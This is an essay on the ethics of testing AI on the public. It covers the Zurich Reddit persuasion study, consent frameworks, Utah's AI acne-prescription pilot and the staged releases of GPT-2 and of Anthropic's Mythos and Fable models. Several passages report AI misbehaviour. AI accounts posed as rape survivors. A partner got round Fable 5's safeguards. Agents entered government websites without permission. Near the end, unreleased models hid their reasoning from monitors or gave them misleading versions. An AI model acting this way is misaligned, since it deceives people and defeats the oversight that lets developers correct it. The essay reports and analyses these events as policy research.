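In 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI could be on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions. Sen and colleagues report that accounts posed as rape survivors and therapists and tailored their replies to what users had shared online. The users thought they were talking to people and didn't know the study existed, so they could neither consent nor withdraw.

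*Public Discourse Sandbox* (Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review board advised that this study would be "exceptionally challenging", because the researchers should inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The researchers later changed the experiment without telling the board. When the study became known, the forum's moderators and Reddit officials condemned it, and Sen and colleagues report that legal action followed.

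People on this forum had asked strangers to change their minds, as the researchers' defenders could point out, but they had asked for arguments, not invented testimony about sexual violence. The Zurich study was worse than Facebook's in this respect, because Facebook had only chosen among real posts by users' friends. Still, it's useful to know how persuasive AI is before people with worse motives find out, and users who know about a study may behave differently, as an AI model may when it detects a test.

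Radivojevic and colleagues propose a compromise. They built a copy of a social network for research, where everyone signs an agreement before joining and knows that some accounts may be AI, although the researchers need not reveal which ones. Participants therefore consent to a limited deception. The results will be weaker evidence about Reddit because participants know that researchers are watching. But the results could still show whether AI accounts change people's opinions at all, which researchers should know before testing real users.

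### Why a product change often needs no review

If Facebook had made the same change to its feed only to keep people on the site longer, the effect on users would have been identical, but no university or journal would have been involved and few people would have heard of it. Whether a review board gets involved depends on who is doing the work and whether they call it research, so a company can often avoid review by treating a test as ordinary product development.

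In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor explains where this gap came from. Bioethicists wrote the main rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979, in response to Nazi medical experiments and the US Public Health Service's four-decade Tuskegee syphilis study. The rules suited experiments with clear limits and a visible group of subjects. Software companies instead keep their products in "continual beta" and observe users in real time, often without the users noticing. Taylor also cites biometric and payment systems tested in refugee camps. A refugee who depends on such a system can hardly refuse to take part, even after a full explanation.

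Taylor also objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although they are the subjects of the experiment. Taylor wants regulators to widen their definition of experimentation to include digital testing.

This is a good proposal, but it could easily go too far. YouTube's agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, and no board could give each one serious attention. Reviewing only tests would also have a perverse effect. A company that tried a change on 1% of its users and measured the results would need approval, while a company that gave the same change to everyone and measured nothing would not. It would make more sense for review to depend on how a change could affect people, whether or not the company calls it a test. A new shade for a button would need no review. A change intended to affect people's moods would, and so would allowing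 a system to write its own reward. (The European Union's AI Act has consent rules for some real-world tests.)

Facebook was also unusual in publishing its experiment. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that social media platforms routinely run large experiments, usually without disclosing them, while outside researchers can rarely run any. If companies face criticism only for the experiments they publish, they have a reason not to publish.

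### Consent through representatives

Even a conscientious developer often cannot ask everyone whom a new technology will affect. Pricing software at two petrol stations affects every driver who might stop there. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger addressed this problem in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, which treats engineering as an experiment on society. When nobody can readily identify the individuals, they propose two requirements:

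- The experimenter has widely published all the information that a rational person would need, in an understandable form.
- A group that represents people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk has consented on their behalf.

A motoring association, for instance, might agree to a trial of pricing software on behalf of local drivers.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel objects to requiring informed consent from everyone affected. This would give each person a veto, however much everyone else would benefit, and so would stop almost any large project. If each person independently had a 1% chance of refusing, a project that affected 300 people would have only about a 5% chance that everyone would agree. A representative group has a similar problem if its decision must be unanimous. If a majority is enough, the people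 who disagree have not consented. Van de Poel thinks such a vote may still be a good way to respect people's autonomy, but doubts that it is informed consent.

Van de Poel also argues that the information a rational person would need may not exist, because the possible harms of a new technology are often less well known than those of a drug.

The objection about information seems less serious than the one about vetoes. People can reasonably agree to an unknown risk if the experimenter admits that it is unknown, and volunteers for the first trial of a new drug do something close to this. But they cannot accept the risk on behalf of bystanders.

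Consent is also difficult when the system keeps changing. AgentX tried 100 changes on Kuaishou's users in three weeks, and users are unlikely to read a consent form for each one. If a system rewrites its own learning rule, even its developer may be unable to describe next month's version. People could still consent to a process with firm limits, such as Kuaishou's SR-Agent.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

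Van de Poel asks what the principles behind consent and the other rules of research ethics would require of a new technology. He takes these principles from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly.

Van de Poel took three codes for research on people, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and part of the Common Rule, and labelled each article with the principles it served. Almost every article served at least one of the four principles. Two articles also assigned duties to particular people, such as doctors, which he labelled separately as responsibility. He then grouped similar rules and adapted them to technology. Where a rule no longer made sense, he asked whether the concern behind it still applied. For example, medical researchers must show that the benefits of a study outweigh its risks. Nobody can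 do that calculation when the risks are unknown, so the new version requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefit.

Seven of the sixteen conditions are about avoiding harm. Before trying a technology on the public, the experimenter should have used every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory tests. Someone should monitor the trial while protecting people's privacy, and should be able and willing to change or stop it. The experimenter should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible and expand the trial deliberately. The trial should stay flexible, so that society does not become locked into the technology, and should not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. The last few of these seven come from the same argument for small steps that Collingridge and others made.

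Two conditions are about doing good. It should be reasonable to expect the trial to benefit society, and it should be clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping it. Clear responsibilities count as a condition for doing good because society benefits from an experiment only if somebody learns from it.

Van de Poel sets four conditions to protect autonomy. Participants should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it, which replaces individual consent with a collective decision. But a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, so he adds three conditions about justice. The experimenter should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. Risks and benefits should be fairly distributed. Any harm should be reversible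 or, if it isn't, the people harmed should receive compensation.

The list leaves out the Helsinki Declaration's requirements that researchers register their studies publicly and publish the results. This is a serious omission for AI, since companies keep most of their experiments secret. A company could satisfy all sixteen conditions without disclosing a harmful experiment, and its competitors could then repeat it unknowingly.

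*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) adapts the conditions to AI in schools. The group, which includes van de Poel, proposes four procedures for researchers and ethics committees: testing in gradual steps, looking for risks and side effects, explaining why a product should work, and democratic oversight. The requirements become stricter across six levels as the AI does more without a teacher. The group recommends gradual testing at the lower levels but would make it compulsory from level 4, where the teacher begins to hand over supervision to the AI. From that level, researchers would also have to ask users about problems instead of waiting for reports.

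This is much easier for a committee to apply than sixteen general conditions. But the scale measures how much an AI does by itself, not how much it changes. A program that only suggests exercises to a teacher would rank low on the scale. If it rewrote its learning rule every night, though, the teacher could be supervising a different program each morning, and the committee would need to treat it more strictly than its rank indicates.

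### An AI that prescribes acne treatments in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients describe their medical history and upload photographs of their face. The AI recommends a treatment, and the patients then have weekly check-ins (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Practising medicine normally requires a licence, but Utah has an office that can temporarily relax such rules to see whether they should change.

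A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives slightly different rules, with two independent physicians in the first stage and monthly audits of at least 10% of cases in the last. To leave the first stage, Nolla must show that the physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and that the AI never missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks unsuitable patients.

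This table applies all sixteen conditions to the pilot and to the worldwide release of a general chatbot. For the pilot, "met" means that the published rules satisfy the condition, since there is little evidence yet of how well those rules work in practice.

| Condition | Utah acne pilot | Worldwide chatbot release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Partly met: Nolla tested many cases first, but a relevant study was unfinished | Partly met: developers test first, but can miss obvious checks |
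| 2. Monitoring, with privacy | Met: monthly reports, and limits on sharing data | Partly met: the company monitors, but outsiders see little |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | Met: the state can end the pilot at any time | Met for some apps, unmet for downloadable weights |
| 4. Contained risks | Met: only low-risk skin treatments | Unmet: people use it for almost anything |
| 5. Deliberate expansion | Met: three stages | Unmet if everyone gets it at once |
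| 6. Flexible, without lock-in | Met: 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year | Often unmet, as other products come to depend on it |
| 7. Society can still cope with surprises | Met: patients can still see human doctors | Unknown |
| 8. Expected social benefit | Met: cheap care where doctors are scarce | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Met: a licensed physician answers for each prescription | Often unclear between developers, app makers and users |
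| 10. Participants know | Unknown | Partly met: users know it is AI, but may not know about tests |
| 11. Democratic approval | Met: two state agencies signed the agreement | Usually unmet |
| 12. Participants have influence | Mostly unmet: patients can report concerns | Mostly unmet: users can rate answers and complain |
| 13. Participants can withdraw | Met: patients can ask for a human doctor at any time | Met for users, unmet for bystanders |
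| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | Met: no patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding | Partly met: age limits are often easy to avoid |
| 15. Fair risks and benefits | Unknown | Unknown |
| 16. Reversible harm or compensation | Met: mostly reversible harm, and compulsory insurance or self-insurance | Partly met: rollback, but compensation may require a lawsuit |

Nolla had some evidence before its pilot began. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases, and Nolla Health (2025) said that it had treated over 50,000 patients abroad. Neither number measures how accurate the AI is without a doctor. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis* lists a Nolla study of its diagnostic AI, involving 30 licensed clinicians, as still recruiting. The company could have finished that study first, but the pilot's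 first stage provides some of the same evidence at little risk, because a doctor must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.

The number of patients in the early stages is reasonable for acne creams but would be too small for more dangerous drugs. If none of the first 100 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without serious harm. Utah faced this problem in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Some of Utah's pilots cover roughly 200 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would be barely more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications and has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats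 abnormal heart rhythms.

The 95% agreement rate measures how often physicians would accept the AI's prescription, not whether patients' skin improved, and physicians who have seen the AI's answer may tend to agree with it. The state's description of the pilot mentions no comparison group. The pilot should be good at revealing faults, but it may not show whether patients do as well as they would with a dermatologist, which Utah needs to know before it changes its rules.

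The law requires the agreements to specify what companies must disclose to consumers, but it is also unclear from the state's description whether patients learn which stage they are in. A doctor must approve the 90th patient's prescription, whereas a doctor might never look at the 700th patient's. Some people would accept the second arrangement for $4.99 and others would not, but patients can make that choice only if they are told which arrangement applies to them.

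Doctors had too little say in Utah's first pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. A working group from the board now discusses proposals before the state approves them, but patients have no comparable role.

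Nolla's patients are better protected than most people in live tests if something goes wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The company must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which returns the system to full physician review. Patients may still have to prove in court that the AI caused their injury.

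The pilot poses a very small risk to bystanders. One of the permitted treatments, clindamycin, is an antibiotic, and overuse of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria that can spread to other people. A pilot with a few hundred patients will hardly affect resistance, but if millions of people used such a service, doctors would have to watch for it, and they would not find it by checking each prescription separately.

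A general chatbot also gives advice about acne, in many countries. It can't write a prescription, which limits the harm, but it can't reliably recognise a pregnant user or a 15-year-old, and no doctor checks a sample of its answers. Utah could meet so many of the conditions because the AI does one job for a defined group of people. A developer can't draw up a list of permitted treatments for a product that also writes software and discusses users' marriages.

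### Weighing the conditions

Van de Poel says the list is "not intended as a checklist". Each condition is an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and people should revise the list as they gain experience with it. This flexibility is necessary because the conditions can conflict. Closer monitoring may invade people's privacy. Telling participants everything may change the behaviour under study. A trial that grows slowly protects people, but it may take years to include the hundreds of thousands of users needed to detect a rare harm.

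Some conditions matter more than others, so a trial can't be judged by how many it meets. Utah's pilot meets twelve of the sixteen, but a trial that met a different twelve could be unacceptable. If it lacked monitoring, the ability to stop, containment and compensation, informing everyone well would do little to make up for that. Those four should be close to requirements whenever serious harm is possible. Other conditions, such as patients' influence over the design, are easier to compromise on when the risk is a few weeks of irritated skin.

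The result also depends on who does the weighing. A developer that wants to launch a product can usually find a reason why some condition does not apply. In Utah, by contrast, clinicians outside the company reviewed Nolla's application, and two state agencies had to sign the agreement. The clinicians and agencies can make mistakes too, but they do not earn money from Nolla's subscriptions.

A trial that meets the conditions on its first day may stop meeting them if the system changes. Suppose Nolla allowed its AI to retrain itself using patients' weekly check-ins. After a few months, the physicians' reviews of the first 500 patients would apply to a model no longer in use, and the information patients received when they joined could be out of date. Nolla's agreement already requires written approval from all parties to change the proposal that governs the pilot. Utah could require the same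 approval for any change in how the AI learns, followed each time by a return to full physician review. Nolla would then have a strong incentive to keep the model fixed and release improvements only in occasional new versions.

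## How developers release models in stages

Nolla's AI gains freedom in three steps, and a serious injury sends it back to the first. Developers of general-purpose models also widen access in steps, which they call staged release. Each step is supposed to depend on what developers learned from the last one, unlike in a slow launch. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers should use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

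### What a developer can widen

A developer can stage a release along at least five dimensions, and most releases combine several of them.

| What widens | Example | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes | Only if the model runs as a service |
| Number of users | Waiting lists and percentage rollouts | Only if the model runs as a service |
| Type of user | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for defenders against cyberattacks | Only if the model runs as a service |
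| Permitted uses | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which does not answer most biology questions itself | Only if the model runs as a service |
| Form of access | Stable Diffusion, first a service and then a download | No |

A developer can reverse a release stage only while no one else has the model's weights, and it may not control when others get them. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

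Even a developer that runs its model as a service cannot take back the knowledge that such a model is possible. Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that secrecy could no longer protect the model because they had already described how it worked.

What the developer changes between stages also affects what it can learn. If 1,000 people use a model safely and the developer then offers it to 10,000 similar people, the first stage is direct evidence about the second. If the developer instead offers the same 1,000 people a larger model, the first stage is less direct evidence because the model is different.

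### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. Given a few lines, it could continue them for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built four versions, with between 124 million and about 1.5 billion weights, and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts.

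OpenAI also had other motives for withholding the model. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who had generated false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and alarmed colleagues with samples. This person said withholding the model was partly symbolic. Staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before then. They had also seen that Google was working on similar systems and wanted to set the terms of the discussion first.

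OpenAI developed the plan as it went along. In its February announcement, it called publishing a smaller model an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first called this a staged release in May.

| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Publishes the version with 124 million weights | |
| May | Publishes 355 million, with sample texts from all four versions | A team in Seattle presents Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, but holds back the largest version |
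| June | | A student in Munich announces a copy of the full model, then decides not to publish it |
| August | Publishes 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish a copy of the full model |
| September | | Salesforce publishes a slightly larger model, and the Grover team publishes its largest |
| November | Publishes 1.5 billion | |

Between steps, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no code for doing so and little sign that the people talking had the skills to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not detect governments or sophisticated criminals.

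OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Participants rated hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version as credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before. This was probably the most useful evidence OpenAI collected for deciding on the final stage, because it gave an estimate of what that stage would add.

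OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on an even mix of human text and text from the largest GPT-2 model, but its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rare. If only 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be false. Further training could also make the model's output harder to detect. When researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writings, it produced ideologically consistent text that was much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

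In November, OpenAI cited many useful applications and "minimal evidence of planned misuse" as reasons to publish the full model. Finding so little evidence could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay discouraged misuse, or that misuse happened where OpenAI could not see it. Without a comparison, nobody could tell which explanation was correct. Solaiman and colleagues found the risks and benefits hard to weigh in advance and called for principled ways of making such decisions.

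### Why the delay depended on other laboratories

Shevlane points out that a staged release delays a technology only if everyone else who could build it also waits. Replicating GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in computing power, which many research groups could afford.

Connor Leahy, the Munich student, used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He thought OpenAI was hoarding information, and he planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, told him more about disinformation campaigns, which only partly persuaded him. Then a researcher at MIRI argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need to be able to take their time over a dangerous model without being ridiculed. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so his decision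 mattered more for the precedent it set than for any harm it prevented.

The Brown students had no such conversation. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no reply. They too used free computing from Google, worth about $500,000, though they thought a frugal person could have done the same work for under $10,000. By Shevlane's account, Google's cloud team wanted to show off its chips, which for a time were the easiest way to train such models. The team could profit from others publishing a risky model without publishing one itself.

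Companies coordinated better than universities. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 trained similar models but waited for OpenAI to release first, although AI21 thought the danger exaggerated. NVIDIA published the code for a much larger model but withheld the weights. Shevlane suggests that companies found coordination easier because their managers can block a publication and their public relations staff worry about what gets published. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish, and those researchers build careers on publishing. He judges the staged release a "partial success" that kept malicious actors from getting a comparable model for about four to seven months.

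Many researchers objected when OpenAI withheld the large versions of GPT-2. Some thought the model was an ordinary advance and that OpenAI was calling it dangerous to advertise it. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought withholding it was more dangerous than releasing it, because outsiders could not study the large versions and build defences. Zellers sent the largest Grover model to researchers who asked by email, after looking up their names online. This gave more people a chance to work on defences, but the name check would not have stopped a competent impostor.

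One weakness of OpenAI's arrangement was that the company chose the few outsiders who could test its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, which would give testers less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through a programming interface instead of publishing the weights. Training a copy also required far more computing power than it had for GPT-2, which made a repeat of the Brown students' project less likely.

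### The stages in use now

By 2026, the companies had added stages before and after the ones OpenAI used for GPT-2. The most capable models now pass through some or all of the following:

1. **Research and internal use.** OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Once someone gives the order, research systems must stop producing output within 35 seconds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal use that involves tools.
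2. **Outside testing.** Specialist companies, government institutes and freelance researchers try to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards.
3. **Restricted access.** Selected organisations use the model for approved purposes.
4. **Gradual rollout.** More customers get access as the developer allows. This is often a matter of capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it staged access for subscribers because it could not predict demand, while customers who paid by usage got the model immediately.
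5. **General release.** Anyone can use the model, usually with automatic filters on dangerous requests.

The 35-second limit would have helped little in the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping the agents. The automatic stop is the more important change because it does not depend on a person recognising the problem.

### How Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models

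In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company worried the model would make large cyberattacks more likely that year. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, so Anthropic gave it first to people who could repair them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

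On 9 June, less than three months after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. It came in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered the flagged requests instead. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, and only the existing partners could use it.

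Anthropic had said in April that a general release would require safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic gave this evidence that it had them:

- With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though the testers in this case did not try to evade the classifiers.
- Outside researchers, offered rewards, spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none.
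- An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.
- The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

The release went ahead despite the last result. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can catch attackers before they succeed. This is reasonable, but the 1,000 hours of testing are weak support for it. By the rule of three, finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is compatible with finding one as often as every 330 hours, assuming that attackers are as skilled as the testers. A few hundred attackers could put in that much time in an afternoon.

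Most of this evidence concerned misuse by people. Anthropic reported that the model itself showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The model's behaviour in AISI's cybersecurity tests was less reassuring.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. The company nevertheless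 trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

This is a clear example of a reversible stage, because nobody else had the weights and Anthropic could withdraw the model from everyone within hours or days. It also shows that a partner with privileged access may still report a fault. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could at least have given the two sides the same four criteria to argue about in June. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into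 a real attack and how easily others could find it.

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the April announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which OpenAI had also promoted by stressing its dangers and withholding it. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of real flaws, whereas OpenAI had feared that people might misuse GPT-2. Anthropic kept the same division in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

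### What the companies require before the next stage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what a developer should be able to argue once a model reaches each one. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model reaches it, the developer should make a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen model weights will make such an attack significantly more likely.

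The policy also covers internal use. One threshold concerns models that AI companies rely on so heavily that the models could sabotage the training of their successors, or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Another applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' progress. If a normal year multiplies a measure of progress by 9, the threshold is a year that multiplies it by 81. This second threshold is the most relevant to self-generating learning systems, but it applies to the speed of research as a whole, so a small system that rewrites its own learning rule could cause harm without coming near it.

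OpenAI also uses capability thresholds. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards at that level. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. A company should update its rules after a serious accident, but if it does so just as a model approaches a limit, outsiders need to be able to compare the old and new requirements.

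Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

All three frameworks therefore cover some of what happens inside the company, but they leave the company to judge most of the evidence. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic, a trust that oversees the company has been able since April to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports but noted that they still relied largely on what the company said about itself.

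### Competition and the weakening of promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keep the risks of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it promises to take only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

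thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it will not follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Anthropic's argument has some force, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably think that. If they all act on it, none of them waits, even if each would prefer that they all did. This is again a case for rules that bind every developer, and Anthropic favours regulation by third parties.

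Companies can also delay a release on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training after a disclosure that agents had, among other things, entered government websites without permission. With GPT-2, several companies had already waited for a competitor, at least for a few months, without any law requiring it.

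### Whether staged release is an experiment

The releases of GPT-2, the Mythos models and GPT-6.1 Astra met the requirements of a controlled experiment only in part.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos and Fable 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Larger models may make disinformation cheaper | Classifiers can keep dangerous abilities from the public | Safeguards can control a more persistent model |
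| Test for the next stage | No fixed threshold | Safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse", with no failure rate | A safety "bar", with no public figure |
| Comparison | Between model sizes, in small studies | With older models, in laboratory tests | With earlier models, in laboratory tests |
| Halted? | No | Yes, for 19 days, by the government | Yes, before release, by OpenAI |

The halts in 2026 are an improvement, because a process that never stops a release gives little reason to believe that it could. But it is hard to hold a company to a standard without a number, since outsiders cannot tell whether a later model met the standard or the company lowered it. Anthropic could have announced in April, for instance, that it would release the model only after 5,000 hours of outside attacks without a universal jailbreak, and that it would suspend access if anyone found one.

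Each stage was also weak evidence about the next, because too much changed at once. Between April and June, Anthropic changed the model, the type of user and the safeguards. Its first partners were companies defending their own software, so their experience could show how skilled the model was but not whether the new classifiers would stop a criminal. Paying people to attack the classifiers tested that better. A small random rollout would not have helped much either, because it might have included no skilled attackers, and a single attacker who succeeded could have published the method.

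A system that rewrites its own learning rule would make this worse, unless the developer froze it at each stage.

### Models that might never leave the company

All of these plans assume that a model will eventually be safe enough to release. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed this about their companies' strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that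 executives would put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to speak to a reporter. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the problem existed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

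One proposal is to keep the strongest models permanently inside the companies, which would sell or share what the models produce. This would prevent the public from jailbreaking the models, and a few hundred employees are easier to monitor than a billion users. People outside could still benefit from the models' work. For example, if a model helped prove a theorem, anyone could read the published proof without having access to the model.

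Anthropic's spokesperson gave the main objection to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in had already shown this. A proof is also unusually easy to share safely because mathematicians can check it line by line, which they could not do with a million lines of software or the design of the next model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Zellers argued about GPT-2. Independent researchers cannot look for faults in a model they have never seen, and other companies cannot prepare for abilities they do not know about. The Glasswing partners could begin repairing their software only because Anthropic let them use Mythos Preview. These are good reasons to give selected independent testers and defenders access, but a company could do that without a general release.

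An internal-only policy would also give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI, and their own staff might misuse it. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from using a model to cause a catastrophe. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it on its own.

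## What the law requires of testing outside the laboratory

Anthropic can recommend controls without adopting them because the law leaves most decisions about testing and releasing general-purpose AI to developers. In other fields, a company often needs official permission before it tests a new product among the public. The laws on modified crops, medical devices and driverless cars differ in who must approve a test, what the developer must show first, who must consent, how long the test may last, who can stop it, and what happens if the product changes during the test.

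### Modified crops and the step-by-step principle

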